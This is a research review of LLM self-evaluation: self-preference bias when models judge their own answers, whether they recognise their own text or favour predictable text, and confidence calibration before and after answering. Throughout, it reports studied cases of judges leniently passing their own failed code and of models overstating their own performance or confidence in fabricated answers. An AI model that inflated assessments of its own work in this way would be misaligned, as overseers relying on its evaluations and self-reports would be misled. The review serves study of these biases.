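Like AUROC, a preference depends only on the order of the ratings, so tests of self-preference miss any inflation that applies equally to all answers. A strict judge can also prefer its own answers without rating them highly. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own medical answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale.

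These judges also assess qualities other than truth. Two correct medical answers can still differ in completeness or in the quality of their sources, and a judge may reasonably prefer one. The evidence conflicts on whether bias is weaker for factual matters. On HealthBench, judges favored their own answers less on criteria about accuracy than on those about communication or emergency referrals. In the regression study, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more bias on factual correctness than on most other qualities.

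Because the answers appear in a fresh prompt, these studies also can't measure the effect of placing an answer in the assistant turn.

Tests with known answers are the most informative about confidence. If a judge is assessing correctness and prefers its own wrong answer to a right one, it has made a factual error. The substitution test suggests that most of these errors would occur no matter who wrote the wrong answer. A model can therefore approve its own mistakes without favoring itself, because the false belief behind the answer also guides the check. Hiding the author or moving the answer to the user turn would not correct that belief.

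## Whether models recognize their own text or find it familiar

Some judges still favor their own text after researchers control for quality and for mistakes that models share, even when the prompt does not identify who wrote each text. One explanation is that the model recognizes its own text and favors it for that reason. Another is that the model favors any text that is familiar, in the sense of being easy for it to predict, and its own text usually is.

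Familiarity can produce self-preference in a judge that has no idea who wrote what. Suppose a judge picks the more predictable of two texts 70% of the time, whoever the authors are, and its own text is the more predictable one in 90% of pairs. It will pick its own text in

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of pairs. The two explanations predict different results in other situations:

| Situation | If the model favors text it recognizes | If the model favors predictable text |
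|---|---|---|
| Its own text against an equally predictable one | It prefers its own | It has no preference |
| Its own text, which it fails to recognize | It gives no extra credit | It still gives extra credit |
| Another model's very predictable text | It gives no extra credit | It gives extra credit |
| The same text with a different stated author | Its rating changes | Its rating stays the same |

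A model might also use familiarity to recognize its own text, taking low perplexity as a clue to authorship. It would then sometimes mistake predictable text by someone else for its own.

### Recognizing one's own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models recognize their own text. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which came with human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize them too. They then showed each model two summaries of an article, one of them its own, and asked it in one prompt to pick the summary it had written and in another to pick the better one.

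The researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to the two options as scores and averaged them over both orders of the summaries. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 reversed its verdict 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better than chance overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. When the models saw one summary at a time and answered yes or no to whether they had written it, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognize its own, and it very rarely answered yes, even for summaries it had written.

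Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised both models above 90% accuracy. Among the trained versions, preference for their own summaries increased nearly linearly with the ability to recognize them. Recognition and preference were also correlated on individual pairs of summaries. Even before training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its preference for that summary at 0.41 in one collection and 0.37 in the other.

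Better writing doesn't explain why the models preferred their own summaries more strongly after training, though it would have justified the change. When the researchers had models compare summaries written before and after training, the average preference for the new ones was 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. A model that can't recognize its own text may claim whichever summary it thinks is better. It would then give the same answer to both questions on every pair, and the correlation would be perfect. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues reported in 2024 that models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of where it came from. Llama 2's failure to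 tell its own summaries from those of stronger models fits this account.

Training can also raise both scores without improving a model's ability to recognize its own text. Suppose a model gives its own summary 55% on both the recognition question and the preference question, and training makes all its answers more decisive, so that it now gives 90% on both. Both scores have risen only because the model is more certain. Panickssery and colleagues found that confidence did become more extreme after training. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between the two scores. They treat this as evidence that the relationship is not a side effect of training, but the same result would be expected if some other factor moves both scores.

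The preference scores also include ordinary errors of judgment, which Roytburg and colleagues found to account for most apparent self-preference.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, looked only at cases of harmful self-preference, where the judge's own answer did not deserve to win. Across about 6,700 of these cases, self-recognition and self-preference still correlated at 0.63. Real differences in quality can't explain this correlation, but it could arise if the judge mistakenly thinks its answer is better and tends to claim the answers it likes as its own.

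In another test, Panickssery and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling the two summaries with their sources and sometimes swapping the labels. On one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The labels had no clear effect on the other collection or for Llama 2. So a belief about authorship can sometimes change a model's preference, but because the labels supplied that belief, the test does not show that models form it on their own.

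### Tests that found little or no recognition

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts asked for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts and said whether it had written each one.

Each of the ten models wrote a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, but accuracy below 90% doesn't prove that a model can't recognize its own writing. A model that claimed 80% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's would clearly have some ability to tell them apart, yet its accuracy would be only 80%. The F1 scores, which reflect both missed texts and false claims, are more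 informative. That hypothetical model would score 0.44, and all ten real models scored below 0.30. GPT-5 and three others almost never claimed a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts.

In a second task, each model chose a text's author from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was 10.3% for one text length and 10.9% for the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the 500-word texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they associated good writing with the best-known developers. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

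A model's ability to name which model wrote a text depends on its information about itself and its competitors. It could find its own text more familiar than any other and still attribute it to another model. The results of Bai and colleagues are evidence against models recognizing their own text, but they don't show whether models find it more familiar.

### How the question changes the result

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement between studies to how each study posed the question. They tested 21 models on summaries, open-ended conversation, answers to safety-related questions, and code. Models typically recognized their own text more accurately when they compared two texts than when they judged one. They were also more accurate when the texts were in the user turn than when they were in assistant turns.

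The test in assistant turns closely resembles self-evaluation. Each text was presented as the model's own, but another model had written half of them. The models were poor at noticing which ones, and their accuracy was close to chance when they saw one text at a time. When a model rates an answer planted in its own turn, the text may therefore contain little evidence that the model didn't write it, especially if the answer is a single letter.

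Quality strongly affected the results. The researchers estimated it with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In user-turn comparisons, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's rating exceeded the other model's. Judges were almost always right against much weaker models but fell below chance against stronger ones. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time. To do worse, it has to systematically pick the other model's text as its own, as it would if it picked the better text.

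The researchers also asked the models, in almost the same words, which text was better. How often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it recognized it, depending on the kind of text.

Models seem to have some ability to recognize their own text even when quality is equal. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each judge would identify its own text against a hypothetical opponent with the same Arena rating. In user-turn comparisons, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 judges, and clearly above it for 17. But an equal Arena rating means that people like the two models' answers equally, and the judge may still prefer its own, perhaps because the style is familiar. If it then picks the text it prefers as its own, it will score above 50% without recognizing anything.

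### Training a model to claim another model's text

If models prefer certain text because they identify it as their own, changing which text they identify as their own should change which text they prefer. St. Amand and colleagues tested this by training some models to recognize their own text and others to claim a different model's text. Each model then ranked answers to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval without being asked who wrote them.

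Training on user-turn comparisons of open-ended conversation had the largest effect. After learning to recognize their own text, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher, and Qwen3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven versions of the training. When GPT-OSS 20B was instead trained to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

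This experiment is better evidence for a causal link than a correlation would be, because the researchers chose which text the model would claim. It is also evidence against familiarity alone as the explanation, unless the training made the other model's text more predictable. However, the models were trained to choose one model's style from a pair, and they may have learned that habit rather than anything about authorship. The habit could then carry over to a question about quality. Training a model to pick the same texts under a neutral name, such as "type A", would separate the two explanations. The experiment also shows only what training can produce, which may not happen in a model without that training.

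### Signals of authorship inside models

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, showed three models with 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, no better than guessing. Because a model's answers may not reveal everything it computes, the researchers then looked for a difference in activations between texts the model had written and other texts.

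They took the activations *h* at the last token and found the main directions in which these vary for the model's own texts, *V*ₒwn, and for other texts, *V*ₒther. For a new text, they measured how much of *h* lies along each set of directions:

$$E_{\text{own}} = \lVert V_{\text{own}}^{\top} h \rVert, \qquad E_{\text{other}} = \lVert V_{\text{other}}^{\top} h \rVert.$$

If the first number was larger, they classified the text as the model's own. They then edited the activations to push the model toward the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen3 8B, 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for a DeepSeek model.

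The result does not fully support Zhou, Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the models can tell their own text apart but fail to express it. Activations contain much information about a text, including its style, and a program trained on labeled examples can often identify an author from style. The same activations also separated human text from ChatGPT's, so the difference is not specific to the model's own writing. The editing step feeds the program's classification into the model, so the higher accuracy mostly reflects the program's ability to identify authors rather than the model's.

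One of their observations does suggest something specific to authorship. When they asked Qwen whether it had written the text, its activations for its own text and for other texts moved further apart, while those for human and ChatGPT text became harder to tell apart. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps can exaggerate differences.

As Zhou, Zhu and colleagues describe it, earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct that affects claims of authorship. Pushing the activations one way along this direction made the model say it had written a text, and pushing them the other way made it deny this, whoever had written the text. The direction represents a claim of authorship, which can be wrong. Researchers could use it to study self-evaluation by shifting the activations while a model rates an answer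 and checking whether its confidence changes.

A model may have better evidence of whether it wrote a text while it is still in the conversation that produced it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can distinguish outputs they intended from words someone else put in their turn. They do so by checking whether the text matches their activations from before it appeared. A model shown the text in a fresh prompt has no such activations. The check also resembles familiarity, since text that matches what a model was about to write is usually predictable to it.

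### Predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that authorship itself doesn't matter. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), each with a request, answers by two models, and a person's verdict on which is better. Eight models from 2023 judged the same pairs of answers. GPT-4 was the most biased toward its own answers, but the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so their main tests of familiarity cover the other six models.

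For each pair of answers A and B, the researchers computed the judge's perplexity on each answer, given the request. They grouped the pairs by the difference between the two perplexities and calculated how often the judge and people each preferred A in each group. If low perplexity only reflected good writing, it should affect the judge's and people's preferences about equally.

Four of the six judges (Koala, OpenAssistant's Pythia model, and two versions of Vicuna) favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. So did three generations of Llama models in an additional test on the same answers. That test could not measure self-preference because the collection had no human judgments of the Llama models' own answers.

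The researchers then compared pairs in which the judge had written answer A with pairs in which it had written neither. For a perplexity difference Δ, the comparison is between

$$P(\text{judge picks A} \mid \Delta,\ \text{A is its own}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{judge picks A} \mid \Delta,\ \text{A is another model's}).$$

If models favor their own answers because they recognize them, the first should be higher, but the two were about the same for four of the six judges. All the models had lower average perplexity on their own text than on others', so a preference for predictable text would lead them to favor their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

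The conclusion may not extend to stronger judges. Vicuna and the other models in the comparison are small by current standards and may be unable to recognize their own text, which would leave familiarity as the only possible cause. The comparison leaves out GPT-4, which had the largest bias here and the best recognition in the study of news summaries. Wataoka and colleagues also found that GPT-4's disagreements with people often concerned style. For a request to list blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while people preferred an answer that went straight to the list.

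### Comparing the two explanations directly

In 2026, Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on the same judgments. They again used the ratio of wrongly passed failures, where 1 means no self-preference. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted all answers into four equal groups by how predictable the text was to that judge, then compared the judge's own answers with others in the same group. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer.

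The first column below is the simple average of the nine judges' ratios before any sorting. It is only a rough starting point because the paper's pooled ratios may weight the judges differently.

| Benchmark | All answers | Most predictable quarter | Own answers the judge claimed | Own answers it did not claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (instructions about form) | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
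| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On code, judges still favored their own answers when the comparison answers were also highly predictable, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of the bias there, although the margin of error runs from 1.10 to 2.61. On IFEval, the small bias disappeared, as expected if familiarity caused it. The health result is weak evidence either way because the nine judges had almost no self-preference on average. Even within one group, a judge's own answers may be more predictable to it than the rest, so the sorting does not fully control for familiarity. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own answers to be useful.

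Recognition made a large difference on code. Judges were lenient toward failed programs they claimed as their own, and strict toward their own programs they did not claim. On IFEval, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But the code result has the same weakness as the earlier correlations. A judge that thinks a program is correct will mark its failed tests as passed, and it may also claim the program because it looks good. The paper describes splitting only the judges' own answers by whether the judge claimed them. Doing the same for other models' answers would show whether judges are equally lenient toward any program they believe is theirs.

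On code, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest. This difference is hard to interpret because long programs offer more clues about their author, but their mistakes are also harder to find.

Chae and colleagues point out that each model in the experiment with labeled story selections chose story elements in a characteristic pattern, so a judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. Yet the judges showed no consistent self-preference without labels. This result depends somewhat on the analysis, because the bias without labels was significant with all ten judges but disappeared after the researchers removed two that gave nearly every selection the same scores. The researchers also did not measure perplexity, and a model may often choose certain story elements without finding a shuffled list of them predictable.

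Chae and colleagues suggest that both halves of their experiment fit a broad version of the recognition account. The judges could not work out who had made a selection, so they showed no preference until a label identified who had. On this view, the preference depends on who the model believes the author is, whether it infers this from the text or reads it in the prompt.

### Language bias beyond perplexity

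Text in different languages provides a useful test of familiarity, because some languages are far more predictable to a model than others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) used MMLU questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. A judge model chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language, and was told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to favor the English answer whether or not it was right.

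To measure predictability fairly, the researchers first recorded how each judge would naturally phrase its reply. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in that style and computed perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. The difference in perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at about −0.3 to −0.4, so judges tended to favor the more predictable answer. Perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation).

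They then tested whether the language mattered beyond its effect on perplexity by fitting

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta + \sum_n \gamma_n\,[\text{language } n] + \varepsilon,$$

where *y* is the strength of the judge's preference for the first answer, Δ is the difference in log perplexity and each γ is the extra effect of a language. Adding the language terms improved the fit, most of all for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba. For Chinese the improvement was small. Zhou, Luo and colleagues note that errors in measuring perplexity would make it look less important than it is.

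This experiment did not involve the judges' own text, so it cannot establish whether recognition or familiarity causes self-preference. But it shows that predictability can affect judgments of fact, and that an apparent preference for familiar text may also have other causes.

### When only the position of the answer changes

Perplexity can't explain ownership bias if it is measured as Wataoka and colleagues measured it, from only the request and the answer. A model with this bias rates the same answer higher in the assistant turn than in the user turn, but the answer's perplexity measured this way is the same in both.

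Perplexity in the full conversation often predicts the opposite of the observed bias, though it is a more plausible explanation because the turn markers change what the model expects. Suppose a model would choose option A 80% of the time and each of the other three about 7% of the time. If a researcher places "B" in the assistant turn, its perplexity there is about 1/0.07 ≈ 14. In a user message that could mention any of the four letters equally often, its perplexity is only 4. A preference for predictable text should therefore lower the model's rating of "B" when it appears in the assistant turn. Yet three of the four options that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted were ones the model would not have chosen, and average confidence still rose.

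In the experiment on city latitudes, Gemma 3 12B's tendency to keep an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model. Changing the attribution may slightly alter the answer's perplexity, but familiarity also doesn't explain such a large effect. A belief about authorship explains it more naturally, and the model can form that belief without recognizing its writing, because the conversation indicates who wrote the answer.

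Familiarity can still matter when the answers differ. A model's own mistake is usually plausible to it and phrased as it would phrase it, while another model's mistake may be harder for it to predict. This difference could explain why the models Kim and Kang tested were slightly more confident in their own wrong answers, even if they didn't recognize those answers as their own.

### Predictability and confidence in facts

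Some direct evidence links perplexity to a model's confidence in factual answers, but the link is weak. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, measures based on token probabilities, as perplexity is, explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. In the language experiment, perplexity was also linked to the choice of one factual answer over another, but that is a different judgment from how likely an answer is to be right.

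Right answers tend to be more predictable, so even a strong link between predictability and confidence would not show that predictability raises confidence. An experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is while keeping its meaning, position and stated author the same. For example, researchers could have a model rate "James Monroe" and "Monroe, James", both in the user turn. If the model gave higher confidence to the more predictable wording across many right and wrong answers, familiarity would be affecting its judgment of the facts.

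## Judging whether one knows, before and after answering

Most of the ratings described so far came from models that already had an answer. A model can also judge from the question alone whether it will answer correctly, before it has an answer to favor. But that judgment misses the evidence an answer provides, since trying to answer may show that the model lacks knowledge it predicted it had.

### What an answer should change

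The two judgments have different targets: the chance of solving the question, and the correctness of one particular answer. For the model that names Jefferson in 27 of 30 attempts, an ideal judge's later ratings are nearly 100% for each "Jefferson" and nearly 0% for each "Monroe", so they still average the 90% it gave beforehand. In general, for a question *x*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{after}} \mid x\,] = p_{\text{before}}.$$

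A model's confidence ratings should vary more after it answers, but their average should stay the same. If the average rises, the earlier ratings were too low or the later ones are too high.

Finlay and colleagues tested whether the difference in targets matters in training. They rewarded a model's first rating for matching the share of its attempts that succeeded, and its second rating for matching whether the specific attempt succeeded. Swapping the two targets raised the expected calibration error of the second rating on trivia questions from 0.082 to 0.128 in a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.111 to 0.256 in a 30-billion-parameter model. On mathematics problems like those in the training data, the swap made almost no difference to the smaller model.

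A rating that a model gives after answering may mostly reflect the question rather than the answer. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the same problems several times and rate each attempt from 0 to 1. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, but typically only 0.048 across attempts at one problem. Some of this consistency is justified, because a model often gets a problem right every time or wrong every time. But in a set of 100 problems, at least one of four attempts was right on 53% of them, while the highest-rated attempt was right on 44%, no better than a single attempt. Because the sample is small, these percentages have a margin of error of about ten points.

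### Seven models on nine datasets

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two judgments in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The nine datasets covered factual recall, mathematics and logic. Each model first stated its chance of success as a percentage, with instructions not to solve the problem. It then received the problem again, solved it, and stated the probability that its answer was correct. The rows for open models below are simple averages of the five:

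| Subject | Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Facts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Facts | Open models | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics | Open models | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
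| Logic | GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Logic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Logic | Open models | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Judgments made after answering were usually better. Across 21 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and subject, AUROC rose in 20 and ECE fell in 19. Most of the individual gains were no larger than the variation between runs, about 0.05, so their consistency is stronger evidence than their size.

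For the two closed models on mathematics, average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Most of the gain in AUROC came from Claude, whose forecasts before answering didn't separate the problems it would solve from the ones it wouldn't.

Of the three subjects, factual recall comes closest to asking whether a model knows something. On factual questions, AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.08 in every model. The closed models' ECE barely changed, and more than half of the open models' average improvement in ECE came from one model, Mistral Nemo. For the open models, AUROC rose more on facts than on mathematics or logic, although Kale describes the gains on facts as the smallest.

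On logic, the closed models' average AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.70. GPT-5.4's AUROC hardly changed, so the apparent exception comes from Claude alone. Claude's ECE improved in these figures, but Kale's next paper contradicts that.

### The same test in two languages

That paper, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), appeared in October and tested the same two closed models in English and Marathi. Its English results for facts and mathematics match those in the July paper after rounding, although the two papers list different datasets. The July paper took its mathematics problems from GSM8K and two other standard benchmarks, while the October paper took them from Mathematics Stack Exchange. It is therefore unclear which questions produced the shared figures, and the October paper can't count as an independent replication in English.

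The AUROC figures for logic match too, but two of the ECE figures don't. Claude's ECE falls from 0.34 to 0.27 in July's paper but rises from 0.341 to 0.472 in October's. Its Brier score also worsens in October's version, from 0.316 to 0.456, which is hard to reconcile with the better calibration in July's paper. Claude's judgment on logic puzzles probably got worse after it answered, in both ranking and calibration. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can produce false certainty.

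Translating the questions into Marathi changed ECE by about 0.05 at most. Three native speakers also wrote 201 questions about local events from Marathi news, and on these both models were far too confident beforehand:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.421 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.558 | 0.616 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

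Answering improved calibration much more here than on English trivia, where it made almost no difference. The models seem to have overestimated their knowledge of these facts until they tried to produce them. Even so, their ratings after answering separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Earlier work recommended the opposite. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposed answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE), in which a model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt collects the answers. The closest comparison is a quiz format in which the model answers the ten questions and then estimates how many it got right.

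AFCE greatly reduced calibration error on expert-level science questions (averaged here over physics, chemistry and biology), but not on college biology, where the models were right 89% to 95% of the time:

| Model | Expert science, quiz ECE | Expert science, AFCE ECE | College biology, quiz ECE | College biology, AFCE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
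| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The pattern is consistent with the idea that leaving out the answers mainly lowers confidence, which helps where a model is overconfident and hurts where its confidence was about right. GPT-4o's AFCE estimates also followed the difficulty of the questions more closely, while the other two models gave similar estimates whatever the difficulty.

The drop can be very large. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 36% right under both formats, but its average confidence was 78% in the quiz and 25% without answers. An ideal judge would have averaged 36% both times. (Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free version. That can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 11 points.)

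AFCE collects one estimate for ten questions, which can't show which of the ten a model knows, so it has no AUROC for individual answers to compare with Kale's. The wording also differs, since "how many you can answer" calls for a forecast of ability, while the quiz calls for a count of successes. Small changes in framing clearly affect these models. When Xu and colleagues told them to respond as an expert or as a layman, their confidence shifted while their accuracy stayed about the same.

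A Carnegie Mellon University study also found that models remained overconfident after answering. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as trivia and identifying sketches, and to estimate their scores again afterward. According to Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both groups were overconfident at first, but only the people corrected their estimates. Cash gives the example of a person who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16.

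The chatbots became, if anything, more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 of 20 sketches, averaged 0.93 correct, and afterward estimated that it had identified 14.40. These were also estimates of a total, and the researchers gathered them over two years from models that are now old. Still, they show that attempting a task does not always make a model's view of its own performance more accurate.

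### A threshold for refusing to answer

Kale's results and AFCE conflict less than they seem to, because inflated confidence can do two different kinds of damage. Suppose that software passes on an answer only if the model rates it at 70% or higher, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The model rates right answers at 80% and wrong ones at 60%, so the software refuses exactly the wrong ones. Now inflate the ratings in two ways:

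| Change | Right answers | Wrong answers | Effect at the 70% threshold | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | Refuses only wrong answers | None needed |
| All ratings rise by 15 points | 95% | 75% | Accepts everything | Move the threshold to 85% |
| Only wrong answers rise by 25 points | 80% | 85% | Accepts everything | No threshold works |

After the uniform rise, AUROC is still 1 and a new threshold restores the original behavior. The selective rise reduces AUROC to 0, so any threshold low enough to accept the right answers also accepts the wrong ones, and a threshold between 80% and 85% accepts only the wrong ones.

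Answering a question can therefore make a model's confidence ratings both more informative and more inflated. Suppose that a model is right on 60% of its questions and, before answering, gives every question a rating of 70%. Those ratings have an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of 0.10. After answering, it gives 95% to the right answers and 75% to the wrong ones. The new ratings separate right from wrong answers perfectly, but average confidence has risen to 87% and ECE to 0.33. Software that accepts answers rated 70% or higher would accept every answer under either set of ratings. With a threshold of 85%, it would accept only the right answers using the later ratings, but would reject every answer using the earlier ones.

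Gemma 4, one of the models that Cao and colleagues tested on 100 problems, comes close to this pattern. Its AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.655 after answering, while its ECE worsened from 0.466 to 0.518. Gemini 3 Flash got worse on both, with AUROC falling from 0.818 to 0.737 and ECE rising from 0.465 to 0.528. A small classifier that combined Gemini's two ratings reached an AUROC of 0.834, slightly above the first rating alone, so the second rating may have added a little information.

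### Judging a coding task

Programming agents, models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, provide a harder test. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One agent wrote a patch. Other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before work started or by reviewing the finished patch. These other agents could explore the code but not run it.

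| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing a patch. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own, so the safe conclusion is that seeing the patch brought no visible benefit. It also didn't consistently raise the models' average confidence, which was already much too high.

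Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible patch distracts the judge from what makes the task hard. In one case, the first judge gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The second judge saw code that looked sensible and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Their test of a different review prompt shows how to tell the two kinds of inflation apart in real data. When they told the judges to look for bugs, GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, a nearly uniform shift that ordinary recalibration could achieve more simply. Claude's fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failing patches would make these ratings more useful for deciding which patches to accept, but so few patches worked that the differences could be due to chance.

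Confidence becomes more informative near the end of some long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' stated confidence at the final step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points on runs that ended in a correct answer and fell by 6 on the others, and it diverged between the two groups in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper attributes this to agents switching between lines of search, so that early confidence refers to a path the agent may later abandon. By the last step, an agent has also gathered evidence that it didn't have at the start.

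### Confidence in fabricated answers

Models sometimes rate their wrong answers higher than their right ones. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) put 200 questions to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had answers that could be checked, and the rest invited fabrication by asking about things like nonexistent people, fictional diseases or future events. The models also rated their confidence in their answers. AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning that a true answer got a higher rating than a fabrication only about a third of the time.

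The marking may explain part of this. Before any checking, 75.8% of replies counted as correct, although only half of the questions had answers. At least a third of the "correct" replies must therefore have declined to answer or rejected a false premise. If the confidence test used the same marking, a model that said "I don't know" and then reported low confidence would have lowered AUROC without reporting high confidence in any made-up answer.

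Mason and Anand collected ratings only after the models had answered, so their result can't show that writing a fabrication makes a model believe it. Kale's October paper has ratings from before and after answering. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude by type of error. For the answers labeled as hallucinated knowledge, the models' average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% after, so they were already confident before they had written anything. However, the definition of this category includes answering "confidently", so the high ratings partly reflect how the answers were classified.

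### Reasoning between the two ratings

In Kale's experiments, the model works through the problem and commits to an answer between its two ratings. In the October paper it was explicitly asked to write out its reasoning, whereas for the earlier rating it was told not to solve the problem. Any improvement in the later rating could come entirely from the reasoning, and the model might have rated its chances as accurately if it had reasoned without giving an answer.

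The same difficulty affects a more controlled comparison by Finlay and colleagues. They trained two baseline versions to match their confidence to the same target, the share of the model's attempts that succeeded. One version stated its confidence before reasoning and the other after answering. On trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.606 before and 0.840 after, and the larger model's was 0.495 before and 0.868 after. Part of that gap is an artifact of training. Attempts at the same question share one target, so ratings made beforehand receive a weak training signal and can collapse to a handful of values. When Finlay and colleagues trained the early rating separately first, the smaller model's confidence changed only modestly between the two ratings. On unfamiliar question sets, it rose by 5 points for right answers and fell by 4 for wrong ones.

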